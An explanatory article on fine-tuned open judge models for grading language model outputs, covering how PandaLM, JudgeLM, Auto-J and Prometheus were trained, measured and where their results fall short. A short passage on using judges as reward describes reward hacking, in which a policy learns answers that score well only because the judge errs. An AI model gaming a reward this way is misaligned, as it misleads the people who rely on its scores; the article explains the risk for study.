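# Fine-tuned open judge models for grading language model outputs

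## What is a fine-tuned judge model?

A fine-tuned judge model is a language model trained further on examples of grading so that it can grade what other language models write. It reads a question and one or more answers, then gives a score or picks the better answer, often with a written critique. The usual alternative is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 that is given grading instructions but no training for the task. Researchers began to publish fine-tuned judges in 2023, and most of the early ones were trained to imitate the verdicts of a stronger "teacher model". Their developers hope that a small specialized model can grade as well as a much larger prompted one, without making users depend on a company that may change the grader.

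### Why open-ended answers are hard to grade

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key, so a short program can't grade the responses as it would a multiple-choice test. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-part questions. One asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A script can check the letters but not whether the post is engaging, and many different posts would deserve a good mark. People can judge how engaging a post is, but this takes time and money.

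The older automatic method compares an answer with a reference text and counts the words they share. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, work this way. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives an example of how this fails. A band called the Rosslyn Mountain Boys released two albums, and the question is how many it would have produced with two more. One answer is "4". The other breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". The reference answer is a 23-word sentence that opens with those four words and ends with "four albums", so the unfinished answer shares more words with it than the correct one does.

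| Answer | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | BARTScore | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" (correct) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 | -1.39 | -5.33 | 10 |
| Truncated sentence | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.76 | -0.78 | -3.76 | 1 |

ROUGE-1 doubles the number of shared words and divides by the combined length of the two texts. The fragment therefore scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 23) = 0.30, while the correct answer scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. Writing the digit out as "four" would raise its score only to 2 × 1 / (1 + 23) = 0.08. BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore use neural networks to compare meaning as well as spelling, but they also rank the fragment higher. The judge's written reason is that the fragment is incomplete and the other answer is correct.

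### What goes in and what comes out

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write the task as a mapping:

(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the two answers, C is the judge's optional critique, and V is its verdict. When the judge grades a single answer, there is no R₂ and V is a score. The prompt contains the grading instructions as well as the question and answers. Singh and colleagues instruct the judge to put correctness first, ignore style and length, and give one letter, A or B, as its final output.

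In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. This works well when the difference is subtle, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs per question, and a hundred make 4,950. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 5, so a hundred models need only a hundred gradings per question. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that separate scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge changes.

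Scores can be converted into pairwise verdicts. JudgeLM, for example, is designed to score both answers and derive a win, tie or loss from the two numbers. However, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that scores and pairwise verdicts can contradict each other. An answer that gets a 5 on its own does not always beat one that gets a 4 when the judge compares them side by side. Pairwise verdicts also aren't always transitive, so a judge that picks A over B and B over C may not pick A over C.

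Two optional inputs, a rubric and a reference answer, can guide the judge's grading. A rubric is a written criterion, often with a description of what earns each score. For a medical question, it might reserve a 5 for answers that give the right dose and warn of interactions. A reference answer is a model answer for comparison, and it matters most when a confident mistake could mislead the judge. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths problems, with each pair shown in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Failures fell to 6 when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem first, and to 3 when GPT-4 solved it separately and its solution was then added to the prompt as the reference.

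### How training produces a judge

Developers start with a set of questions and answers for which they have, or are willing to assume, the right verdict. There are three methods for turning this set into a judge.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs. To train a judge this way, developers have a teacher model grade many answer pairs, keep the gradings that reach the right verdict, and train the student model to reproduce their text. For the earliest judges, developers treated the teacher's verdict as the right one.

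Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of gradings of the same input, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong one. Training makes the right grading more likely relative to the wrong one, and measures the change against the model's original probabilities so that the model does not drift too far from them. DPO therefore uses the wrong gradings, which SFT discards.

Reinforcement learning can train a judge without text from a teacher. The judge writes its own gradings, a program compares each verdict with the known one, and each grading that matches receives a reward. GRPO, a widely used variant, samples several gradings of the same input and reinforces those that do better than the rest of the group. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, the judge can develop a way of reasoning that no teacher wrote down.

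### Two uses for a verdict

Developers use judges to evaluate finished models, for instance to rank chatbots or check whether a new version beats the old one. They also use judges to supply reward during training. The model being trained, called the policy, generates answers, the judge scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Traditionally, these scores come from a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number. A judge that fills the same role but writes its verdict as text is called a generative reward model.

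Providing rewards is the more demanding use of a judge, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including answers that score well only because the judge is wrong about them. This is called reward hacking. Best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score, creates a milder form of the same pressure.

### Agreement, correlation and consistency

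Agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches a label, and it depends heavily on who supplied the label. The largest JudgeLM model matched GPT-4, its own teacher, on 89% of its validation set, and human annotators on 75% of a different test set. Humans also disagree with one another. On MT-Bench, two human experts gave the same verdict 81% of the time when Zheng and colleagues excluded ties, and 63% when they included them.

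Some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 prompted judges and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance cannot explain all of this gap, although they attribute it to chance. With three equally common labels (first, second, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably account for much of the remaining gap, because the agreement figure excludes pairs that humans called a tie and the kappa figure appears to include them.

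For scores, researchers usually report correlation, which measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with human scores, not whether they match. If people score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect but the exact agreement is zero. That judge would rank models well, but if it were used to select answers that deserve at least a 4, it would miss the one people scored 4.

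In pairwise comparison, consistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places. Suppose a judge grades ten pairs, each with one clearly better answer, which happens to come first every time. A second run then reverses the order within each pair.

| Pairs | Better answer first | Better answer second | Same answer picked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | right | yes |
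| 5 to 9 | right | wrong | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | yes |
| Total | 9 of 10 right | 4 of 10 right | 5 of 10 |

The judge is 90% accurate in the first order but only 40% accurate in the reversed order, so running only the first would overstate its accuracy. Its verdicts are consistent on 50% of pairs, and kappa over all twenty gradings is 0.30. On pairs 5 to 9 it picked whichever answer came first, and on pair 10 it was wrong in both orders. Because a consistent verdict can still be wrong, Singh and colleagues report "consistent accuracy", which counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders. The judge's consistent accuracy here is 40%.

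RewardBench, a public test of how often a judge or reward model picks the better of the given answers, always lists the better answer first, so Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order before using it. Otherwise, a program that always output "first" would have got full marks.

### Position bias

The judge in the table has a position bias, which means it tends to favour an answer because of its position. This bias was strong in early prompted judges. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues gave three models pairs of very similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 kept its verdict after the answers were swapped in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was hard, since even people could sometimes not tell the answers apart. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reports that swapping the answers could still overturn a verdict when the prompt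 told the judge to disregard order.

A judge might change its verdict when two answers are swapped because of random variation rather than position bias, so *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) repeated identical prompts as well as swapped ones, across 12 judges and more than 100,000 gradings. Among capable judges, the bias was more than random variation. It shrank as the gap in quality between the two answers grew, while the length of the answers had little effect. The bias is therefore worst when the answers are close in quality, which is also when a grader is most needed.

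Position bias varies widely among newer models. Norman and colleagues measure it as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first answer, over both orders. The judge in the table, which picked the first answer in 15 of 20 gradings, would score 0.25. In spring 2026, the newer models' scores ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Repeating a test in one order does not reveal this bias. Despite its bias, Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 when it graded the same items again.

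A judge's bias depends on the task as well as the model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. On a set of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which swapping the order of the two answers exposed a bias in the same model. In 794 of them, the model picked whichever answer came second both times.

Small open models still often change their verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) prompted four models of up to 8 billion parameters to grade pairs from JudgeBench, a test whose labels are based on correctness. Swapping the order changed 32–50% of verdicts. The original verdict was right 60–69% of the time when it survived the swap, but only 47–51% of the time, about chance, when it flipped. A flip is therefore a useful warning sign, though it doesn't necessarily mean the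 judge was guessing. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell an original research design from a copy with a planted flaw. When the more capable models were right in only one order, their explanation for the right choice identified the flaw in over 86% of cases, so they had usually found the evidence but did not act on it in the other order.

Fine-tuning does not remove the bias by itself. Before its developers added any countermeasure, a 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM trained on 3,500 examples gave the same verdict 73% of the time when the two answers were swapped. When its verdict changed, it favoured the first answer about three times as often as the second. The standard precaution when grading is to run the judge on both orders and record a tie unless the two verdicts agree, which doubles the computation. In the table, this rule leaves five decided pairs, four of them correct.

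### Open weights, open data, open recipe

Developers call a judge "open" in different senses. Open weights means anyone can download the model's parameters and run the model on their own machines. Open training data means the developers have published the questions, answers and verdicts the model learned from, so others can look for errors or train a different judge on them. An open recipe means the developers have published the code, prompts and settings in enough detail for others to repeat the training.

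JudgeLM is open in all of these senses, with conditions. Zhu and colleagues released the models, the code, and 100,000 training examples with GPT-4 judgments that cost them about $4,000. They also listed detailed settings, including the learning rate. The data are for academic research only, because OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to develop competitors. Anyone can retrain the judge on the stored judgments, but extending them to new questions in the same way requires GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has not released.

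## How were PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J trained?

PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J, all from 2023, were trained by supervised fine-tuning on a teacher model's gradings, starting from a model in Meta's LLaMA family or a descendant of one. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, needed a cheap grader to pick the best of many training runs. Zhu and colleagues studied how JudgeLM improved with model size and more training data, and how to reduce its biases. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, wanted Auto-J to handle many kinds of request, and to score single answers as well as compare pairs.

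In the table, 7B means 7 billion parameters.

| | PandaLM | JudgeLM | Auto-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Alpaca's 52,000 instructions | 105,000 from four instruction datasets | Mostly real chatbot conversations |
| Answers | Five tuned models of about 7B | 11 open models, plus reference answers | Many models, from public preference datasets |
| Teacher | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Main filter | Verdict must survive a swap | Scripts remove bad reference answers | Pairwise verdict must match a human's |
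| Training set | 300,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 3,436 pairs and 960 single answers |
| Output | Verdict, reason, reference answer | Two scores, then reason | Reasons, then verdict or score |
| Base model | LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 2 70B | Vicuna 7B, 13B, 33B | LLaMA 2 Chat 13B |

### PandaLM

Stanford's Alpaca project had fine-tuned LLaMA on 52,000 instructions, and later projects usually copied its training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Wang and colleagues suspected that other models needed different settings. Testing this required comparing many trained models, which would be expensive with human graders or a paid model.

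The questions in PandaLM's training data came from Alpaca's dataset. The answers came from five base models (LLaMA, Bloom, Cerebras-GPT, OPT and Pythia), all tuned on the same data with the same settings. Their answers were paired, and GPT-3.5 graded each pair. In one training example, the question asks for an example of qualitative data, and the two answers are customer feedback and a customer review. GPT-3.5 calls it a tie, gives a one-sentence reason, and adds a reference answer of its own, an interview transcript. PandaLM learned to write the verdict, the reason and the reference answer, in that order.

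Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade each pair in both orders to counter its position bias. They discarded malformed outputs and pairs with conflicting verdicts, which left 300,000 samples. This filter removes noise, but it probably also removes many close calls, where the bias is strongest. It keeps pairs that got the same wrong verdict in both orders.

The test set's instructions come from a separate collection, but the same five models wrote the answers. Three hired annotators labelled 2,500 pairs, and Wang and colleagues dropped those on which the annotators disagreed strongly, which left 999. Agreement on the remaining pairs was high, with a kappa of 0.85 to 0.88, partly because of this selection.

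PandaLM 7B matched the human label on 59.3% of these pairs, against 63.0% for GPT-3.5 and 66.5% for GPT-4. A rule that always chose the second answer would have scored 47.2%. The 70B version reached 66.9%, slightly above GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues recorded a tie whenever swapping the two responses changed the verdict, which lowers these figures. PandaLM 7B had 297 ties, while the annotators had 105, so at least 192 of its 407 errors were ties on pairs where the annotators had a preference. GPT-4 had 330 ties, so at least 225 of its 335 errors were of the same kind.

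Fine-tuning helped. Without it, LLaMA 30B reached only 42.2% even with five worked examples in its prompt, and Vicuna 13B, a chatbot built on LLaMA, reached 35.2%.

It is less clear that the written reasons helped. Wang and colleagues trained another PandaLM on the verdicts alone, and its accuracy fell to 47.25%. They conclude that reasons and reference answers help a model understand the task. But 47.25% of the 999 test pairs is 472, the number on which people preferred the second answer, and the model's other reported scores also fit a judge that picked the second answer almost every time. The training run probably failed outright, in which case its low accuracy isn't evidence that the reasons help.

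### Choosing training settings with PandaLM

Wang and colleagues then used PandaLM 7B for its intended job, choosing training settings. For each of the five base models, they tried all 80 combinations of five training lengths, four learning rates, two optimizers (the algorithms that update the model) and two schedules for changing the learning rate. PandaLM compared the resulting models in blocks of 20, then compared the winners of the blocks.

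Human graders used 170 instructions to compare each final winner with the same base model trained on Alpaca's settings. The last column of the table gives the average score on four standard tests (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA), first with Alpaca's settings and then with PandaLM's.

| Base model | Wins | Losses | Ties | Standard tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 82 | 21 | 67 | 48.8 → 50.3 |
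| Bloom 7B | 79 | 23 | 68 | 41.7 → 41.4 |
| Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | 88 | 25 | 57 | 38.4 → 37.5 |
| OPT 7B | 68 | 26 | 76 | 41.0 → 41.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 82 | 31 | 57 | 41.6 → 42.6 |
| Average | 79.8 | 25.2 | 65.0 | 42.3 → 42.6 |

Human graders preferred the PandaLM-selected version about three times as often as the Alpaca version. GPT-4 also preferred it, but by a smaller margin, with an average of 47.0 wins to 26.2 losses. Scores on the standard tests barely changed, and two of the five models scored slightly lower. Cerebras-GPT had the largest drop in test scores and the most wins with human graders.

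Because people, not PandaLM, did the grading, this is good evidence that the selected settings beat Alpaca's, but weaker evidence that finding them took a trained judge. Alpaca trains for three passes through the data, while the best settings that Wang and colleagues describe mostly used four or five, and they did not test a simpler rule such as training for longer. The 170 instructions also came from PandaLM's test set, and Wang and colleagues call them a validation set, so the search may have used the same instructions as the final comparison.

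### JudgeLM

Zhu and colleagues used more varied questions, sampling 105,000 from four public datasets (Alpaca-GPT4, Dolly-15K, GPT4All-LAION and ShareGPT) after scripts had removed items whose reference answers were plainly wrong, irrelevant or harmful. Eleven open models, including LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, answered the questions. For each question, Zhu and colleagues added the dataset's reference answer to the models' answers and picked two from the combined set at random.

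GPT-4 gave each of the two answers a score from 1 to 10 and then explained the scores. It graded the answers to every question twice, once with the reference answer in the prompt and once without. Zhu and colleagues spent roughly $4,000 on labels, or about four cents per training question. They set aside 5,000 questions for validation and checked GPT-4's grading of those by hand.

JudgeLM was fine-tuned from Vicuna. Without this training, Vicuna 13B failed to write a usable pair of scores on 77% of the validation questions, while JudgeLM wrote one on every question.

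JudgeLM writes its scores before its reasons, so a user who only wants the scores can stop it after one line. On a single GPU, stopping early cut the time to grade 5,000 pairs from 6 hours 40 minutes to 24 minutes. Putting the reasons first made little difference to agreement with GPT-4.

### Swap augmentation and reference drop

In an early version of JudgeLM, position bias affected the judge's explanations as well as its scores. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a request to categorize four flowers. One answer labelled each flower as a shrub, an annual or a perennial, and the other only repeated the list. The judge gave 8 to whichever answer came first and 6 to the other. When the repeated list came first, the judge praised it for "correctly categorizing the flowers as Lilac, Daisy, Marigold, and Chrysanthemum".

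Swap augmentation counters position bias during training. For every example, Zhu and colleagues add a copy with the two answers and their scores swapped, so that position carries no information about which answer is better. A judge trained this way gave the categorized list 8 and the repeated list 2 in both orders, though in the second order its explanation still confused which assistant had written which answer.

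Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of swapping on a 7B judge trained with 3,500 examples. Consistency rose from 73.45% to 78.89%, but agreement with GPT-4 only from 75.87% to 76.51%. The share of pairs on which the swap exposed a preference for the first position fell from 19.83% to 15.34%. Using 10,000 original examples instead gave almost the same consistency, 78.25%, but raised agreement to 78.89%. Swapping therefore reduces the judge's order effects without requiring new examples, but new examples do more to improve its judgments of quality.

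A judge can also make mistakes because it doesn't know the subject. One question asked which of seven companies made semiconductors and which made cloud software, and JudgeLM gave 8 out of 10 to an answer that called Intel and AMD cloud-software companies. To address this, Zhu and colleagues use a method they call reference support. They train the judge on prompts that include a reference answer, with judgments that GPT-4 produced using the same reference.

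This creates a new problem, because people who use the judge won't always have a reference. "Reference drop" deals with this by removing the reference from a random subset of the training examples and substituting the grading GPT-4 gave without it. The table compares the options, again for a 7B judge with 3,500 examples.

| References in training | Reference when grading | Agreement with GPT-4, % | Consistency, % | Shifts to first position, % |
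|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 75.87 | 73.45 | 19.83 |
| None | Yes | 73.09 | 67.75 | 29.44 |
| All | No | 75.69 | 73.40 | 20.89 |
| All | Yes | 80.15 | 81.23 | 11.55 |
| Some (reference drop) | No | 76.86 | 77.13 | 17.30 |
| Some (reference drop) | Yes | 80.35 | 81.24 | 11.48 |

Zhu and colleagues describe a "format bias" that harms judges both when references are added after training and when they are removed, but almost all the harm came from adding them. A judge trained without references got worse when it received one, even though the reference contained the information it needed. A judge trained with references did about as well without them as the judge trained without them. A judge trained with reference drop did at least as well as the matching specialist in each setting, so there is little reason to train two judges.

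The gain from references is harder to interpret. GPT-4 changed its scores on most samples when it saw a reference, so the judge was trained on different scores and also had the reference to read. Agreement may have risen partly because GPT-4 and the judge could both check answers against the same reference, which makes grading easier.

### More data or a larger model?

The next table gives JudgeLM's agreement with GPT-4, then its consistency, when it grades without references. The first four rows are plain models. The last row adds swap augmentation, reference support and reference drop.

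| Training examples | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 75.87 / 73.45 | 80.61 / 78.91 | 85.38 / 85.16 |
| 10,000 | 78.89 / 78.25 | 83.19 / 81.90 | 87.49 / 86.40 |
| 30,000 | 81.43 / 80.89 | 84.39 / 82.99 | 88.84 / 87.34 |
| 100,000 | 83.71 / 82.62 | 85.87 / 83.01 | 90.06 / 87.93 |
| 100,000, all three methods | 81.11 / 83.57 | 84.33 / 85.01 | 89.03 / 91.36 |

Larger models and more training data both increased JudgeLM's agreement with GPT-4, but model size helped more. The 33B model trained on 3,500 examples agreed with GPT-4 more often than the 7B model trained on 100,000. Going from 3,500 to 100,000 examples raised agreement by 7.8 points at 7B but only 4.7 at 33B.

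Most of the improvement in consistency came from a weaker preference for the first position. Between the smallest and largest set-ups, the share of pairs whose verdict shifted towards the first position fell from 19.8% to 6.9%, while the share shifting towards the second fell only from 6.7% to 5.2%.

The last row shows that, at full scale, the three methods together made every model more consistent but lowered its agreement with GPT-4 by 1.0 to 2.6 points when no reference was available. The small ablations don't show this drop. Losing some agreement may be a good trade for consistency, since GPT-4 also has a position bias, which a judge that copied it perfectly would share.

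JudgeLM's advertised agreement of over 90% is with GPT-4, and it matches the figure for the plain 33B model in this table. *Codifying the Judge* (2026), which still uses the JudgeLM and PandaLM datasets, cites the result more generously, as matching human grades more than 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report 90.7% agreement with one human annotator on their own benchmark, but the figure on PandaLM's human-labelled test set was 75%.

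### Auto-J

Li and colleagues first defined 58 scenarios for the requests people make, such as writing a recipe, correcting code or planning an event, and wrote 332 criteria for grading the responses. A plan, for example, should be clear, feasible, creative and thorough, and should also meet general standards such as accuracy.

Auto-J's training questions and answers came from public datasets in which people had already chosen the better of two answers. A fine-tuned LLaMA 2 13B classifier sorted the questions into scenarios. It classified 73% of its test questions correctly, so GPT-4 must sometimes have graded with criteria for the wrong scenario.

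For each pair, GPT-4 received the question, both answers and the scenario's criteria. It listed only the factors that separated the answers, then gave a decision. According to GAIR-NLP's code and data release, *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023), GPT-4 first worked out its own answer to exam-type questions. Li and colleagues kept a grading only if its verdict matched the existing human preference, and kept at most 100 per scenario. This produced 3,436 pairwise examples, 2,801 of them from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Twenty-odd scenarios reached the cap, but code simplification has only one example and note summarization has two.

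The 960 single-answer examples needed a different procedure because GPT-4 stuck too closely to the criteria when grading a single answer. Li and colleagues had it write two critiques, one with the criteria and one without, then merge them and add a score from 1 to 10. In one example, a user requested a plan for a five-day trip to France and received one for four days. Both critiques mentioned the missing day. The one without criteria also mentioned how far the Côte d'Azur is from Paris, and the one with criteria suggested adding a budget and a timetable. The merged critique included all of these points and gave the plan a 5.

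These gradings are harsh. Only 34 of the 960 scores are 7 or higher, and a likely reason is that the prompt told GPT-4 to write only about shortcomings. Auto-J seems to have learned to find fault too. In a critique that Li and colleagues present as a success, it criticized a grilled salmon recipe for giving no specific cooking times, then quoted the recipe's "5-7 minutes" and "3-4 minutes". It also complained that the recipe didn't explain how to tell when the fish was done, although the recipe's instructions were to cook it until it flaked easily with a fork.

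Auto-J is a single model trained on both pairs and single answers, and the prompt determines which task it performs. As with JudgeLM, a copy of every pair was added with the answers swapped. The single-answer examples were also duplicated to preserve the balance, for a total of 8,792 examples. The criteria were left out of the judge's input because early versions that were given them often just paraphrased them. Auto-J had to learn the criteria from GPT-4's critiques instead.

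The pairwise test has 1,392 human-labelled pairs, 24 for each scenario, and counts a judgement as correct only if it is right with the two responses in both orders. In the final version of their paper, Li and colleagues report accuracy of 54.8% for Auto-J, 61.9% for GPT-4 and 29.0% for LLaMA 2 Chat 13B, the model they started from. Auto-J gave the same verdict in both orders for 83.4% of pairs, compared with 48.6% for the starting model and 85.9% for GPT-4. Because the starting model used a different prompt, training may not explain the whole gain.

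Li and colleagues also trained a version of Auto-J on the verdicts alone, and it scored 55.0%. Writing reasons neither helped nor hurt accuracy in this test, which is another reason to doubt PandaLM's steep drop in the same kind of test. A scalar reward model trained on the same pairs scored 54.5%. Auto-J and the reward model were also about equally good at choosing the best of 32 answers. When LLaMA 2 Chat 7B wrote the answers, GPT-4 rated Auto-J's choices 8.34 out of 10 on average and the reward model's 8.42. When Vicuna 7B wrote them, the averages were 7.97 for Auto-J and 7.94 for the reward model.

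Auto-J's scores were much better for ranking models than for grading individual answers, because averaging over many questions cancels much of the error in single scores. Across 53 open models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, its average scores all fell between 4.3 and 5.7, yet its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.97 with GPT-4's. The two judges' scores for individual answers had a correlation of 0.57.

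### Who labelled Auto-J's training data?

GPT-4 wrote every critique, verdict and score that Auto-J learned to reproduce, and the human preferences served only to filter the pairs. GAIR-NLP's data files record the human preference and GPT-4's verdict in separate fields. *JudgeBench* (2024) correctly describes the data as public preference data with added GPT-4 judgments, but *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) lists the annotation as human.

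The confusion is understandable because the filter keeps only pairs on which the two fields agree. GPT-4's judgments of the 960 single answers were not checked, because there were no human scores to compare them with.

PandaLM's training labels came from GPT-3.5, and people labelled only the test set. *JudgeBench* incorrectly describes PandaLM as fine-tuned on crowdsourced human preferences.

### What the three judges share

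All three models learned to imitate a teacher model, and none of the data filters let them learn from corrections of its mistakes. Auto-J's filter comes closest because it compares GPT-4's judgments with people's. But when the two disagreed, Li and colleagues discarded the pair instead of training on the human's choice.

The developers also tested each judge on data much like its training data. PandaLM's test set has new instructions, but the answers come from the same five models. Auto-J's test set covers the same 58 scenarios as its training data and draws mostly on the same datasets. Humans did label the PandaLM and Auto-J test sets. JudgeLM's validation set has the same question sources and 19 categories as its training set, and the same teacher model labeled both.

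This makes comparisons between the judges hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, PandaLM's base model, on 3,500 of their own examples, and it agreed with GPT-4 on 71.3% of JudgeLM's validation set. PandaLM, trained on 300,000 examples, agreed on 68.6%. Zhu and colleagues credit the quality of their data, but their examples also matched the test. PandaLM did worse on Auto-J's test, where it agreed with people on 38.9% of pairs, although that test counts a verdict that changes when the two answers are swapped as an error, while PandaLM's own test counts it as a tie.

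## How does Prometheus grade by a rubric that the user writes?

PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J grade by general standards of quality learned in training. A user who cares about something narrower can't easily change those standards. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a judge that takes the standard as part of its input. The user might ask whether an answer is playful, readable by a child, or formal enough to send to a boss, and then describe what earns each score from 1 to 5.

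GPT-4 could already grade by a user's rubric in 2023, but Kim and colleagues wanted an open, cheaper alternative. They estimated that using GPT-4 to grade 16 models on 1,000 questions could cost over $2,000.

### The Feedback Collection

Existing training sets covered only a few broad criteria, so Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a new one, the Feedback Collection, in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand.
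2. GPT-4 read four of these at a time, invented a new rubric and paraphrased it. Repeating this produced 1,000 rubrics.
3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that would test it, and a reference answer worth a 5 for each instruction.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five more answers, one for each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score.

The resulting dataset has 20,000 instructions and 100,000 graded answers, 20,000 at each score. GPT-4 wrote the instructions to fit the rubrics because many random pairings would make no sense, such as a maths problem with a rubric about formality. It also wrote the parts in separate steps, because the answers for different scores came out much alike when Kim and colleagues asked for everything at once.

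Prometheus then fine-tuned the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA 2 Chat to write the feedback first and the score second. The table shows an item from its test set, which was built in the same way.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input: instruction | Explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it |
| Input: answer to grade | Five short paragraphs that mention a "biochemical reaction", chloroplasts and C6H12O6 |
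| Input: rubric | Can a non-expert understand the answer? A 1 is full of jargon, a 3 is somewhat clear but still challenging, a 5 is completely clear |
| Input: reference answer | Compares plants to little chefs whose ingredients are sunlight, water and carbon dioxide |
| Output: feedback | The technical terms and formulas could confuse a non-expert, and a simple analogy would have helped |
| Output: score | 3 |

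A judge grading general quality might well give this answer a high score, since it explains the process in order and ends with a summary. Under this rubric, it loses two points for its vocabulary. The feedback in the table is GPT-4's, and Prometheus also gave a 3 for similar reasons. GPT-4's feedback wrongly credits the answer with using analogies.

### Balanced lengths, balanced scores and a reference answer

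Language models used as graders often favour longer answers. To keep Prometheus from learning this preference, Kim and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to give every answer as many sentences as the reference answer. Answers at each of the five scores therefore average about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). This removes length as a clue during training, but it doesn't show how Prometheus would grade a padded answer. The test answers were also similar in length, and Kim and colleagues did not resolve the question.

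The equal number of training answers at each score also keeps the judge from learning to guess the most common score. Scores in FLASK, an existing dataset with 12 broad rubrics, were heavily skewed towards 5, and a judge trained on similarly skewed data could have done well by guessing 5.

A small judge model might fail to solve the task itself, but with a reference answer it only has to compare the response with that answer. A wrong reference could still lead to a wrong grade.

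### Simulated scores

The scores in the Feedback Collection are simulated, because GPT-4 wrote each answer to match a given score instead of grading a finished answer. For a score of 2, the prompt told it to write an answer "that would get a score of" 2, and the answer kept that label even if it deserved a different one.

Kim and colleagues' results show how far an answer's intended score can differ from the score a grader gives it. When GPT-4 graded the answers in their test set, Feedback Bench, without knowing the intended scores, its grades had a correlation of only 0.74 with those scores. Random variation in GPT-4's grading explains little of this, since its scores from separate runs had correlations of 0.93 and 0.95 on two other tests, Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench.

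Prometheus 13B reached a correlation with GPT-4 of 0.86 on Feedback Bench, higher than GPT-4's own. The correlation was only about 0.47 on Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and FLASK, where real chatbots wrote the answers and GPT-4 graded them in the ordinary way. Prometheus had probably learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes a deliberately mediocre answer, which is a different skill from spotting a real chatbot's accidental faults. Kim and colleagues suggest that the correlation was lower because these three tests have shorter and less detailed instructions than the training set. Both explanations may be right.

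### Agreement with people

For their main comparison with human scores, Kim and colleagues chose 45 items, each with its own rubric, from Feedback Bench, Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench. Prometheus 13B's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

With only 45 items, the difference between Prometheus and GPT-4 is too small to show which is better. The 95% confidence interval around Prometheus's correlation of 0.897 with the human graders runs from roughly 0.82 to 0.94. The conditions also suited Prometheus, because the human graders saw the same rubric and reference answer as the judge, and the sample left out maths and coding.

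Prometheus did worse in a larger test in 2024, when largely the same team compared judges' scores with human scores on 2,000 FLASK answers. Prometheus 13B's correlation with the human scores was 0.449, about the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo's 0.450 and well below the 0.679 of a newer GPT-4. FLASK's rubrics are broader than the ones Prometheus was trained on, but the claim that it matched GPT-4 clearly did not hold in this test.

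People also compared the written feedback and preferred Prometheus's to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. Three annotators judged 45 items, so this figure comes from at most 135 choices and is only weak evidence of a real preference. The annotators most often rejected GPT-4's feedback for being too general and Prometheus's for being too critical.

Specific feedback can still be wrong. In one example, Suresh faces a pole just after sunrise, and the pole's shadow falls to his right. The shadow points west, so he is facing south. A chatbot answered that he was facing east. GPT-4's feedback gave the correct direction, but an annotator marked it as too abstract. Prometheus's feedback was longer and more detailed, but it incorrectly gave the direction as west.

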